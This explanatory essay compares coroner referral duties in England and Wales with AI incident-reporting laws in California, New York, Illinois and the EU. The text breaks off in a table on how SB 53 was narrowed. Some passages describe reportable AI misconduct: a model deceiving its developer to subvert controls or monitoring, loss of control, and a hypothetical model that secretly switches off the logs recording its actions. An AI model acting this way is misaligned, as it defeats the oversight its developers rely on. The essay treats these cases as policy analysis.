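# Coroner Referral Lists as a Model for Mandatory Reporting of Serious AI Incidents

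## How deaths are referred to a coroner

A coroner referral list sets out the circumstances in which a named official or professional must tell a coroner about a death. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written similar lists for artificial intelligence, which require the company behind an AI system to report listed events to a public authority. A closed list requires reports only in the circumstances it names, while an open-ended list also covers cases its drafters did not name. A legislature can also rely less on lists and have an independent reviewer look at every case. England and Wales moved in that direction on 9 September 2024, when the government abolished one of its two national lists for referring deaths and made independent review of every death compulsory.

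### The coroner, the registrar and the certificate

A coroner is an independent judicial officer who investigates deaths that are violent, unnatural or unexplained, or that occur in state detention. The investigation may include a post-mortem examination and may lead to an inquest, a court hearing to establish who died, and when, where and how. Each area of England and Wales has a senior coroner, and the coroner for the area where the body lies normally handles the case.

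A registrar is the local official who records deaths. Every death in England and Wales must be registered, according to the Ministry of Justice's coroner statistics, and most are registered without an inquest. An informant, usually a relative, gives the registrar the personal details. The cause of death normally comes from the medical certificate of cause of death, on which a doctor who attended the person states the cause to the best of their knowledge and belief. Registrars are not doctors, and they work from the certificate and what the informant tells them, without seeing the body or the medical notes.

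Section 1 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* fixes which deaths a coroner must investigate. The duty arises when the coroner has reason to suspect any of three things:

- the person died a violent or unnatural death;
- the cause of death is unknown;
- the person died in custody or otherwise in state detention.

"Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, and the custody ground applies even if the death looks natural. Section 1 does not define "unnatural". The Ministry of Justice's *Guidance for registered medical practitioners on the Notification of Deaths Regulations* (2022) treats a death as typically unnatural unless it resulted entirely from a natural disease running its course, with nothing else implicated. On that reading, most fatal accidents are unnatural deaths.

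A coroner's duty to investigate applies only once somebody has made the coroner aware of the body. Coroners do not look for deaths themselves, so the law requires certain people who hear about deaths, the duty holders, to report some of them. It specifies which deaths through triggers, which are circumstances that make a report mandatory.

Under section 1, a coroner who receives a referral may first make whatever enquiries seem necessary to decide whether the duty to investigate arises. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a patient whose notes record palliative care at home but whose general practitioner was unavailable to certify the death. The coroner can hand such a case back, and a doctor then signs the certificate in the ordinary way. A referral list can therefore be wider than section 1 without requiring a full investigation of every case on it.

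### The registrar's list, until September 2024

Registrars were an obvious choice to hold the reporting duty because they heard of nearly every death. Under regulation 41(1) of the *Registration of Births and Deaths Regulations 1987*, a registrar who learned of a death had to report it to the coroner, on an approved form, if any of the circumstances in the regulation's six lettered items applied.

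Item (a) covered people whom no doctor had attended during their last illness. The first part of item (b) applied when the registrar had been unable to obtain a duly completed certificate. The second part applied when the registrar had a certificate but it appeared, from the form or otherwise, that the certifying doctor had seen the person neither after death nor within the 28 days before it. Seeing the person at either time was enough to avoid a report on this ground, so a doctor who had last seen the patient six weeks before death could still meet the requirement by viewing the body.

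That second part shows how easily a legislature can adjust a trigger based on a countable fact. For two years from March 2020, emergency legislation allowed a sighting by any doctor to count. A 2021 amendment put the 28-day figure into the permanent text.

Item (c) required the registrar to report a death whose cause appeared to be unknown. Item (d), the broadest, applied when the registrar had reason to believe that the death was unnatural, that violence, neglect or abortion had caused it, or that there were suspicious circumstances. Item (e) covered deaths that appeared to have happened during an operation or before recovery from an anaesthetic. Item (f) covered deaths from industrial disease or industrial poisoning, but only where this appeared from a medical certificate.

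A registrar could settle some of these items by looking at a form, but others required an opinion about how somebody had died.

| Trigger in regulation 41(1) | What the registrar went by | Form or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No doctor in the last illness | The certificate, or the lack of one, and the informant's account | Form |
| (b)(i) No duly completed certificate | The paperwork itself | Form |
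| (b)(ii) Certifying doctor did not see the person in time | Mainly the particulars on the certificate | Form |
| (c) Cause apparently unknown | Mainly the cause as the doctor wrote it | Mostly form |
| (d) Unnatural death, violence, neglect, abortion or suspicious circumstances | Anything the registrar read or heard | Judgement |
| (e) Death under operation or anaesthetic | The certificate or the informant's account | Mostly form, since the test is one of timing |
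| (f) Industrial disease or poisoning | The contents of a medical certificate | Form, given some idea of which diseases come from work |

The sorting is imperfect. A registrar reading "mesothelioma" on a certificate had to know that asbestos causes it, and it could be unclear whether a vague entry under cause of death amounted to an unknown cause. But the drafters seem to have recognised the difference, since they confined the registrar to the contents of a certificate for industrial disease but did not limit where the "reason to believe" could come from for unnatural deaths.

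The registrar's list was open-ended because "unnatural" and "unknown" can both cover deaths that nobody had in mind in 1987. Without items (c) and (d), it would have been a closed list that a careful clerk could apply, with predictable errors. The clerk would have referred the death of an old man with long-standing heart failure because his doctor had last visited five weeks before and had not viewed the body, but would have missed a poisoning if the doctor had mistaken it for heart failure and completed the certificate properly.

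Items (a) to (f) did not include death in custody, one of the three grounds in section 1. A prisoner who died of a properly certified cancer, for example, fell under none of them. Other people had a duty to report such a death to the coroner, and the registrar reported it only if they should have done so but had not.

### The abolition of the registrar's duty

The Registrar General removed regulation 41 ("reference to coroner") through the *Registration of Births and Deaths (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (SI 2024/885). The amending regulations were made on 3 September 2024 and came into force six days later.

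The change was part of a wider reform of death certification centred on the medical examiner, a senior doctor who independently reviews every death that a coroner does not investigate. In *Guidance No 47*, the Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the coroner service, says the principle is a clean division of labour in which medical examiners scrutinise natural deaths outside custody and coroners scrutinise deaths that fall under section 1. A registrar with concerns about a cause of death now takes them to the medical examiner, who refers the case to the coroner where appropriate.

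The registrar still has a duty to raise concerns, though a narrower one. Under regulation 12 of the *Medical Certificate of Cause of Death Regulations 2024*, the registrar must consult a medical examiner when an informant gives information suggesting that the certified cause may need revision. The medical examiner then either invites the attending doctor to revise the certificate or explains to the registrar why not.

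The Chief Coroner identified at least one gap left by the abolition. When a family brings home the body of someone who died abroad, the 2024 rules on certificates do not apply, so no medical examiner reviews the death under them. Registrars no longer act as a check on these cases either. The Chief Coroner therefore advises that the relevant coroner should always be told of such a death early, even if it appears natural.

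None of this applied to the rest of the United Kingdom. In Northern Ireland, section 7 of the *Coroners Act (Northern Ireland) 1959* still requires registrars of deaths to notify the coroner, along with doctors, funeral undertakers, householders and people in charge of institutions where the deceased was living. They must do so immediately if they have reason to believe that the death resulted from, among other things, violence, misadventure or negligence, or happened "in such circumstances as may require investigation". Failing to notify the coroner is an offence punishable by a fine.

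Scotland has no coroners; the procurator fiscal, the local public prosecutor, investigates sudden and unexplained deaths. Registrars also appear to have a duty to report certain deaths to that office, although the legal basis for this duty is harder to identify. The *Registration of Births, Deaths and Marriages (Scotland) Act 1965* does not list which deaths to report; section 28 covers what happens after a registrar reports a death under the Registrar General's instructions. The Scottish Government's *Dealing with mass fatalities in Scotland* lists 17 categories of death that a registrar "is expected to report". The 2020 update of *The Procurator Fiscal and Fatal Accident Inquiries* (2015), a factsheet from Medical Protection, which advises doctors on legal matters, describes the duty as statutory.

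### The doctor's list, which remains

Doctors in England and Wales have had to follow the current list since October 2019, when the *Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019* replaced guidance issued by individual areas, according to Swansea Council's *Coroner* page. Any registered medical practitioner who learns of a death must notify the senior coroner if at least one of the circumstances in regulation 3(1) applies. The duty is not limited to the doctor who treated the patient, although the Ministry of Justice expects that the doctor qualified to write the certificate of cause of death will usually notify the coroner.

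With the changes that the *Cremation, Coroners and Notification of Deaths (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* made from 9 September 2024, the circumstances are these:

- (a) The doctor suspects that the death was due to one of nine causes: poisoning, even by a normally harmless substance; contact with a toxic substance; a medicine, controlled drug or psychoactive substance; violence; trauma or injury; self-harm; neglect or self-neglect; medical treatment or a similar procedure; or an injury or disease attributable to any job the person ever held.
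- (b) The doctor suspects that the death was unnatural, although it fits none of those nine causes.
- (c) The doctor attended the person before death and, after taking reasonable steps to find the cause, considers it unknown.
- (d) The doctor suspects that the person died in custody or other state detention.
- (e) The doctor reasonably believes that no doctor attended the person before death.
- (f) The doctor reasonably believes that an attending doctor exists but is not available within a reasonable time to prepare and sign the certificate.
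- (g) The doctor has taken reasonable steps to identify the dead person and cannot.

Item (b) is a residual clause, which covers deaths that are of the same general kind as the listed ones but fit none of them. Item (c) is the unknown-cause clause. Together they make this list open-ended too, but its named causes are far more specific than anything in regulation 41(1).

Items (e), (f) and (g) depend on fairly plain facts, but most of the others depend on suspicion. The Ministry of Justice guidance shows some of what a doctor has to work out. A death is "due to" a listed cause if that cause contributed more than minimally, negligibly or trivially. Acute alcohol poisoning counts as a listed cause, but liver disease from years of drinking does not. The neglect item does not cover a patient with dementia who gradually stops eating, unless other people neglected them. A patient who made a documented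 and informed decision to refuse treatment does not count as having neglected themselves.

The ministry's guidance on medical treatment seems to set a higher threshold for notification than the Regulations. It tells doctors to notify only where they believe that the procedure caused the death, while the legal test in regulation 3(1)(a) is whether they suspect it. A surgeon who thinks it possible but unlikely that an operation killed the patient might therefore have to notify under the Regulations but not under the guidance. The guidance wording dates from March 2022, and the ministry has since updated its *Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019 guidance* for the 2024 changes. The Chief Coroner regards the circumstances for referral as substantially unchanged by those changes.

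The rules were nonetheless loosened in 2024 by a change in which doctors can certify a death. Previously, only a doctor who had attended the last illness could do so. Now an "attending practitioner" is any doctor who attended the person before death, however long before. The old 28-day trigger has no counterpart on the doctor's list. If a general practitioner last saw a patient two months before an expected death and did not view the body, the registrar once had to refer the death automatically. The same practitioner can now certify it if the cause is clear, and a medical examiner's check of the certificate replaces the automatic referral.

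A doctor who has to notify the coroner must do so as soon as reasonably practicable, but the Regulations set no fixed deadline and no penalty for failing to notify. The doctor must notify in writing, except in exceptional cases, and must state which of the circumstances requiring notification apply. The doctor does not have to notify if he or she reasonably believes that the coroner has already received a notification under the same Regulations or, since 2024, a referral under the rules on certificates. The Ministry of Justice advises that the doctor must still notify if the family or the police have reported the death, because their report may lack the full medical picture.

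### A death some days after a fall

Suppose a woman of 84 trips at home, breaks her hip and goes into hospital. Nine days later she dies there of pneumonia. The hospital doctor who treated her writes the certificate, and her daughter goes to register the death.

If this happened in 2023, both lists applied. The doctor had to consider the trigger for trauma or injury, which the ministry's guidance says includes accidents such as falls. Regulation 3(1) sets no maximum interval between an injury and a death, so the nine days did not matter in themselves. The doctor had to notify the coroner if they suspected that the fall had contributed more than minimally to her death, for instance because the fracture had kept her in bed and this had led to the pneumonia. Notification was not required if the doctor sincerely thought that the pneumonia was unconnected with the fall.

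If the doctor had not notified anyone, the registrar's only possible ground for reporting the death was item (d), unnatural death. The other triggers, which the registrar could check from the paperwork, did not apply. A doctor had attended the woman in her last illness, seen her within 28 days and completed the certificate. The certificate gave a cause of death that was not an industrial disease, and she had not died under an anaesthetic. If the certificate mentioned the broken hip as well as the pneumonia, the registrar had good reason to believe that the death was unnatural and had to report it. If it gave only pneumonia, the registrar had to report the death only if the daughter mentioned the fall and the registrar thought that it made the death unnatural.

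Suppose instead that surgeons repaired the hip and she died a week later from a blood clot, a recognised complication of the operation. The registrar's trigger for operations would not have applied, because she had already come round from the anaesthetic, but the doctor's trigger for medical treatment would have applied if the doctor suspected that the operation had led to the clot. The ministry's guidance on that trigger expressly includes recognised complications.

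If she dies today, the doctor has essentially the same duty, but the registrar no longer has one. If the doctor misses the significance of the fall and certifies pneumonia, the certificate and the relevant health records go to a medical examiner. The examiner must make any enquiries that seem necessary and take reasonable steps to discuss the cause of death with the daughter or another suitable person, who can then raise anything that might call for a coroner. If the examiner concludes that the 2019 duty to notify arises, or cannot confirm the cause, the examiner must refer the death to the coroner. If the daughter first mentions the fall later, at the register office, and her account suggests that the certified cause may need revision, the registrar consults the medical examiner instead of reporting the death to the coroner.

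The coroner decides what happens next, whoever made the referral. If there is reason to suspect that the fall played a real part in the death, the death is unnatural and section 1 requires an investigation. If the coroner decides that the death was natural, the coroner sends the case back to the doctors with reasons, and they certify the death.

The registrar's role would be different elsewhere in the United Kingdom. In Belfast, a registrar who had reason to believe that the woman died, even indirectly, through misadventure would still have to notify the coroner. In Glasgow, the Scottish Government's 17 categories include "any death resulting from an accident", so a registrar who knew that the fall had led to her death would not need to decide whether an old woman's accident at home counts as unnatural.

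## What AI companies must report today

AI incident laws, like coroner referral lists, specify who must report, what triggers a report, the deadline and which public body receives it. The duty nearly always falls on the developer, the company that trains the model or supplies the system. Much of this law does not yet apply to anyone. California's duty has applied since 1 January 2026, but New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the companies behind the largest general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, but the better-known duty in Article 73 of the AI Act will apply to almost nobody until December 2027.

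### California's four incidents

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. The developer must report any "critical safety incident". The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives four kinds, which can be labelled as follows:

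- Weights: somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.
- Catastrophe: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
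- Deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The catastrophe and deception triggers both depend on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition sets a quantity of harm: a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It also limits how the harm can come about. The model must be doing one of these things:

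- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

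Suppose an engineering firm relies on a frontier model's faulty calculations, and a bridge collapses and kills 60 people. The developer would not have to report the collapse under SB 53. The death toll is high enough for the catastrophe trigger, but the model was doing none of the things listed in the definition. The other triggers do not apply either, because nobody tampered with the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and the model did not deceive its developer.

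The statute does not specify how much harm must actually occur to meet the catastrophe trigger, though the natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm passes one of the two thresholds. Because the definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" risks, a developer might also argue that it excludes a disaster nobody could have foreseen. That would be an odd result for a reporting law, and a court might well reject the argument.

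The weights and loss-of-control triggers have a far lower threshold of harm, since one injured person is enough, even if the injury is minor. Loss of control is hard to recognise because the statute does not define the phrase. A developer can count injuries, but it has to judge whether it has lost control of a model, much as registrars once had to judge whether a death was unnatural.

Deception is the only one of the four triggers that applies before anyone has been hurt, but it is narrow. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer to get around the customer's restrictions does not count. Someone at the company must also conclude that the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

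A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule speeds up some reports but doesn't expand the list of reportable incidents, because it applies only to incidents that meet one of the four triggers.

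The report must include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A doctor notifying a coroner must likewise state which of the listed circumstances apply. The agency must review every developer's report, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The agency's first annual summary, which will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, is not due until January 2027.

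Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) must also send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries might reveal a near miss, but this duty does not require companies to report particular events.

### New York and Illinois

New York's list was originally wider than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version required developers to report any "safety incident" within 72 hours, including events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or unauthorised access to a model's weights. Neither example required anyone to have been hurt, so the Act covered near misses,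 events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Hochul had meanwhile negotiated an amendment with the legislature. She signed it on 27 March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the earlier text. New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's four types of critical safety incident and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The only near misses from the original that remain reportable are the narrow kind covered by the deception trigger.

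Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which lists the same four incidents. The House passed it by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that this made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers.

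The Illinois Act takes effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the general start date, and 1 January 2028 for the audits and for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so the duty to report incidents begins on 1 January 2027.

Illinois and New York give developers less time than California does. In Illinois, a developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's RAISE Act uses the same test but offers an alternative, 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred. It does not state which deadline applies when the two differ. A company that formed a reasonable belief on Monday and completed its internal review two weeks later could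 try to count from the review, although that would defeat much of the purpose of a 72-hour limit. Both states also have California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

"Reasonable belief" is still a higher threshold than the one for doctors in England and Wales, who must notify the coroner of most listed causes as soon as they *suspect* them. California's reporting period starts when the incident itself is discovered, which may be later still.

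The three states chose different recipients. New York developers will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Illinois developers will report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. As in California, these bodies must review the reports and may pass them to other parts of government. However, none of the three reporting provisions requires the recipient to open anything like a coroner's investigation.

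The penalties also leave a gap, because they apply only to large developers, while the duty to report covers every frontier developer. A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model on investors' money would have a duty to report but no penalty for failing to, much like a doctor in England and Wales.

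### Whether federal law displaces the state lists

No federal statute appears to have displaced these laws. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law overriding state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers events up to June 2026. That month the administration set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state duties stand unless Congress or the courts remove them.

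In July the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had in effect created a national framework without federal action. That seems right for incident reports, since a company could hardly run separate reporting processes for New York and the rest of the country.

The state laws allow for a federal standard to replace their own reporting rules. In each state, the agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates state law. Congress does not need to act, because a guidance document can qualify. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard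 only if it also required independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own.

### The European definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act starts from the harm. Article 3(49) counts an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) disruption to critical infrastructure, or to the running of it, that is both serious and irreversible;
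- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to require a report, whatever the system was doing at the time. The fundamental-rights item, which has no parallel in the American laws, could cover a recruitment system that unlawfully screens out older applicants, even though nobody is physically injured.

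Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report these incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. High-risk systems are those with a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams, and those that are certain regulated products or their safety components. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. This limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law affecting people in several member states.

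A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report. It must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the system from the market. Article 73 has the company that made the report carry out the first investigation, whereas a doctor who reports a death hands the question of cause to the coroner.

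If the deployer, the organisation using the system, identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

If an AI system is a medical device, or if its provider already has equivalent reporting duties under certain other EU laws, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The provider reports other harms through the existing channel.

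### When Article 73 applies

Article 73 formally became applicable on 2 August 2026, the general start date of the AI Act. A few days earlier, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the rules on which it depends. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, to two later dates:

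- 2 December 2027 for systems in the list of sensitive uses;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the regulated products they belong to.

EU legislators postponed the AI Act provisions that make a system high-risk, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. The most sensible reading is therefore that no provider has to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027.

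Even after that date, the reporting duty will not cover many existing products. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk regime until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus recitals extend this exemption to new units of the same type and model. A company that began selling a recruitment system in 2026 could therefore keep selling it unchanged in 2029 without having to report serious incidents under Article 73. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

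The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report will usually go to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. The same applies to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then passes the information to the national authority. Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

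As of early December 2026, the Commission's guidance on Article 73 still seems to be a draft. The AI Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. A Commission notice from December 2025, which the European Office of Cyprus reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, still listed the guidance among documents to be developed during 2026. The duty itself does not apply for another year, so the delay has little immediate effect, but providers designing their reporting systems have only the draft to work from.

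### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A separate European duty applies to the companies that SB 53 was written for. Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not suspend it.

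Article 55 contains no deadlines in days. Those come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's timetable for a first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
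- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause of a death or of disrupted infrastructure is enough to require a report. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the Commission's form for these reports to 4 November 2025. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*), so the two European duties have separate forms and instructions.

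The five-day item goes beyond the harms in Article 3(49). On its face, it applies to a serious breach even if no one is harmed, so it is the only item in the European timetable that describes a kind of event rather than a harm.

### How the lists differ

The table sets the triggers side by side. The last column marks those that can apply to a near miss.

| Trigger | Required harm | Duty holder | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
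|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US states:** unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, model weights | Death or bodily injury | Frontier developer | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency and Attorney General | No |
| **US states:** catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Frontier developer | As above | As above | No |
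| **US states:** loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Frontier developer | As above | As above | No |
| **US states:** model deceives its developer to subvert controls | None, but materially increased catastrophic risk | Frontier developer | As above | As above | Yes |
| **US states:** any of these four incidents, if it poses an imminent danger | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developer | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority | Only through the deception trigger |
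| **EU, Article 73:** any incident or malfunction of a high-risk system | Any harm in Article 3(49) | Provider; deployer if it cannot reach the provider | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No |
| **EU, Article 55 and Code:** serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Any harm in Article 3(49) | Provider | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
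| **EU, Code:** serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | None stated | Provider | 5 days | AI Office | Yes |

A developer applying a state list has to identify the kind of event first and then, for three of the four triggers, measure the harm. Under the European definition, the harm is enough if an AI system within the law's scope led to it. The bridge collapse was outside SB 53 because of what the model was doing. But if the model counts as one with systemic risk, the Code would require a report to the AI Office within ten days for the same 60 deaths, or for a single death.

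CSIS concluded that the European regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. That is fair overall, but some incidents are reportable only in America. Suppose a frontier model doing routine coding work inside the company that built it secretly switches off the logs that record its actions, and an engineer notices the next morning. Nobody is hurt and no outsider gains access. California requires the developer to report the episode if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU probably does not require a report, because the episode involves no death, damage or infringement of rights and would be hard to call a serious cybersecurity breach. If thieves copied the same model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have to report the theft to the EU within five days but would not have to report it to California.

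None of the three state laws requires reports of near misses in general, and neither does the AI Act. The 2024 definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, include a separate term for this category, "serious AI hazard", which means an event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident. European medical device law, which predates the AI Act, shows that a legislature can require such reports. It defines a serious incident to include events that "might have led" to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, so manufacturers of AI systems that count as medical devices must already report some near misses.

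In the terms used for coroner lists, the state laws are closed lists because they have no residual clause. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. The European definition is harder to classify. It has no residual clause either, so a harm outside its four items is not reportable. But it does not specify how the harm must come about, so it can cover failures its drafters did not foresee, and the phrase "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" is about as open to interpretation as "unnatural" in the coroner lists.

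None of these laws has an unknown-cause clause. A doctor who cannot explain a patient's death must notify the coroner for that reason, but an AI developer that cannot explain an incident may have no duty to report it. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report once it has grounds for a reasonable belief that one of the four incidents has occurred. Under Article 73, it must report once it has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was a cause. If a hospital's computers fail during an operation and the developer of the AI system running on them cannot tell whether the system was involved, that uncertainty is not in itself a reason to report.

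## The case for a closed list

A developer that cannot tell whether its AI system contributed to an incident may not know whether it must report the incident. Supporters of a closed list think such a developer should not face a fine for guessing wrong. They want the legislature to name the reportable events in advance and leave everything else to voluntary reporting.

### Fair notice, secrecy and the cost of reading reports

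American lawyers call the first part of this argument fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law demands before the state punishes them for not doing it. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made a similar argument against an early version of California's SB 53. It complained that the definition of catastrophic risk lacked "clear and objective thresholds" and could penalise developers acting responsibly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. It also feared investigations based on "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done".

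A closed list also helps the agency that receives the reports. If every company reports the same few kinds of event, the agency can count them and compare one year with the next. But if each company decides for itself what is serious, a rise in reports may only mean that one company's lawyers have become more cautious. This matters in California because the state's annual summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. In Europe, the software trade association BSA (2025) made a related request for "clear, consistent, and interoperable rules" and for proportionality in what counts as a serious incident.

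Reading reports also costs money. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Assembly vote, estimated that the Office of Emergency Services' continuing costs could be "in the low millions of dollars annually". An earlier version of the bill sent the reports to the Attorney General, and the state's Department of Justice expected that version to require eight staff and $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Both estimates include other work, but the Office of Emergency Services must review every report developers send, so needless reports take up staff time.

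This argument is stronger in Europe than in California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told legislators that only "a limited number of labs" train models of the size it covers. Even a broad list would therefore bring in reports from few companies. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will apply to any company that sells a high-risk recruitment or credit-scoring system.

Supporters also worry that sensitive information in the reports could leak. An incident report may explain how an intruder got in or how a model defeated a safeguard. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might try to obtain what developers send to the state. Their warning concerned the regular summaries of risk from internal use, but an account of an unfixed weakness would be at least as useful to an attacker. SB 53 exempts incident reports from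 the public records law, which keeps them from competitors but does not stop hackers. A shorter list leaves less sensitive material in the state's hands, though the reports most useful to an attacker may also be the ones the agency most needs.

Some safety advocates have also favoured a short list. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, praised the bill's "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents", but the list it praised was broader than the one that became law.

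### How California narrowed its list

Wiener brought SB 53 to the Assembly committee in July 2025 with four triggers and agreed there to add a fifth. The 5 September version had four again, three of them narrower, and those four became law.

| Trigger | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alteration or removal of them | Only if death or bodily injury results |
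| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same wording, but a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury only |
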